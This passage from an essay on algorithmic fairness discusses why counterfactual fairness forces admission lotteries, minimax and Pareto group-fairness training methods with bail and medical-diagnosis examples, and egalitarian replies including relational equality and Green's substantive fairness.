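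Every efficient policy admits the best applicants in each group down to some cut-off, so with two groups the college has two cut-offs to choose. The number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates together determine both. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, and those rates can then match only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds.

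They also simulated 100,000 college applicants, with one group having fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average scores. For each causal definition of fairness they tested, ignoring the definition would have let the college have both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Counterfactual fairness required a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission.

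To see why, take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Under counterfactual fairness, their chance must equal the average chance across the scores they might have had in the other group. Since no chance in that average can be higher than theirs, every one must equal it. So if they could have had any score there, everyone in the other group must have the same highest chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

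A smaller case shows what a lottery loses. Suppose 500 people from each group apply for 500 places:

| Chance of graduating if admitted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 200 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 |

A lottery admits about 250 people from each group, and 340 of the 500 would graduate. The college could instead admit 240 of the stronger applicants from A, all 200 of the stronger applicants from B and 60 others from B. It would then have 260 students from B and 426 graduates.

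The lottery result has exceptions. In the earlier example, a test gave one group exactly ten extra points. Each score in one group therefore corresponded to a single score in the other, so separate cut-offs were counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

The larger limitation is that the stakeholders considered value only graduation and diversity, so "every stakeholder" means everyone who has only those two goals. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect an applicant's prospects might prefer the lottery, but would have to defend admitting fewer students who will graduate and fewer disadvantaged students for the sake of that principle.

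### Helping the worst-served group

Minimax training keeps the concern for disadvantaged groups but drops the demand for equality. It looks for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible. Emily Diana and colleagues describe a method in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021), which works roughly as follows:

1. Train a model that minimizes a weighted average of the groups' errors.
2. Measure each group's error.
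3. Give more weight to the groups with higher errors and train again.
4. After many rounds, use a random mixture of the models.

Suppose this changes the diagnostic model's error rates from 5% and 15% to 7% and 12%, and no available model does better than 12% for the second group. Training then can't lower the highest error rate any further. Rigobon notes that progress can also stop because several groups are tied for the highest error rate and lowering one group's rate would raise another's.

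Minimax alone doesn't rule out levelling down, because a model with error rates of 12% for both groups has the same maximum as one with 7% for one group and 12% for the other. Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro deal with this in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) by also requiring that no other model be better for one group without being worse for another.

The choice of groups and errors matters. In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) divide each protected group by people's actual outcomes and minimize the highest false positive or false negative rate in any group. They prove that at least one false positive rate and at least one false negative rate are tied for the highest, unless the best model gives everyone the same prediction. They report lower worst-group errors than existing methods on several datasets, including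 one of toxic comments, without retraining the underlying model.

This version gives a troubling answer for bail. In the running example, the highest error rate is the 40% false negative rate. If the court knows only the length of each record, it can reduce the highest rate to 30% by also jailing a randomly chosen quarter of the people with short records. But this raises group A's false positive rate from 15% to 30%. The method counts a missed rearrest as a harm to the released defendant, who is the one person who clearly benefits from it. Minimax requires measuring what is bad for people, and error rates often measure that poorly.

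It works better for diagnosis, where both kinds of mistake can harm the patient. Zietlow and colleagues repeatedly checked which group their model served worst and added synthetic images of that group to the training data. With four groups, defined by sex and the correct answer, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With only two groups (men and women) and fewer images, the lowest accuracy rose slightly, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25 percentage points.

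Such gains are not guaranteed. The minimax method in the last row of Tan and colleagues' table left both groups worse off on most of the datasets. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) adds that these methods may not help when the task is much harder for one group.

### What egalitarians can reply

One reply is that equality matters as a relation between people rather than a pattern in their results. Elizabeth Anderson and others hold that inequality is bad when it prevents people from living together as equal citizens. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss two American cases which show that levelling down can damage or support such relations. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Everyone lost access to the pools, but the closure expressed contempt for Black residents.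 Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this temporary loss as a sign of respect.

The relational view can therefore justify some levelling down, but it hardly justifies the hospital's, because giving 100 more patients a wrong diagnosis does not help anyone live as an equal. A developer who withholds a model until it works acceptably for both groups would be a closer parallel to Benton County. Even that is hard to defend if patients would get worse diagnoses while they waited.

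A second reply is that measuring parity can expose neglect. Suppose the diagnostic model makes more mistakes about the second group because its developers collected few scans from them. A rule that accepted any error rate below 20% would give the developers no reason to collect more, whereas the gap between 5% and 15% suggests that they could do better. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures as warnings, and Zietlow and colleagues recommend gathering more data on the worst-served group. This reply justifies measuring the gap, but it doesn't justify closing it by whatever method is easiest.

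Egalitarians can also object that any bias in arrest records also biases welfare calculations. If police arrest people in group A twice as readily as people in group B, risk estimates based on those records may be 60% for a defendant in group A and 30% for an equally dangerous defendant in group B. A court trying to prevent as much harm as possible might then detain only the defendant in group A. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to error rates and calibration, which rely on the same records.

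Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* questions whether to choose between models at all. If every available model would serve an unjust institution, even the best one may not be worth using. Green's approach, called substantive fairness, starts from the social hierarchy behind a disparity. Reformers can try to reduce the inequalities that make one group look riskier, or change the decision so that a bad prediction does less harm. In the running example, a legislature could end pretrial detention for most charges. The gap in false positive rates might remain, but most people flagged by mistake would no longer be jailed before trial.

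A consequentialist could support the same reform, because widening the options is often the best way to make people better off. Green's approach is more useful to a legislature than to a judge, who cannot rewrite the law, but it gives an engineer a reason to refuse to build a tool. Applying it also requires evidence about effects, including those on crime victims in the group it is meant to help.
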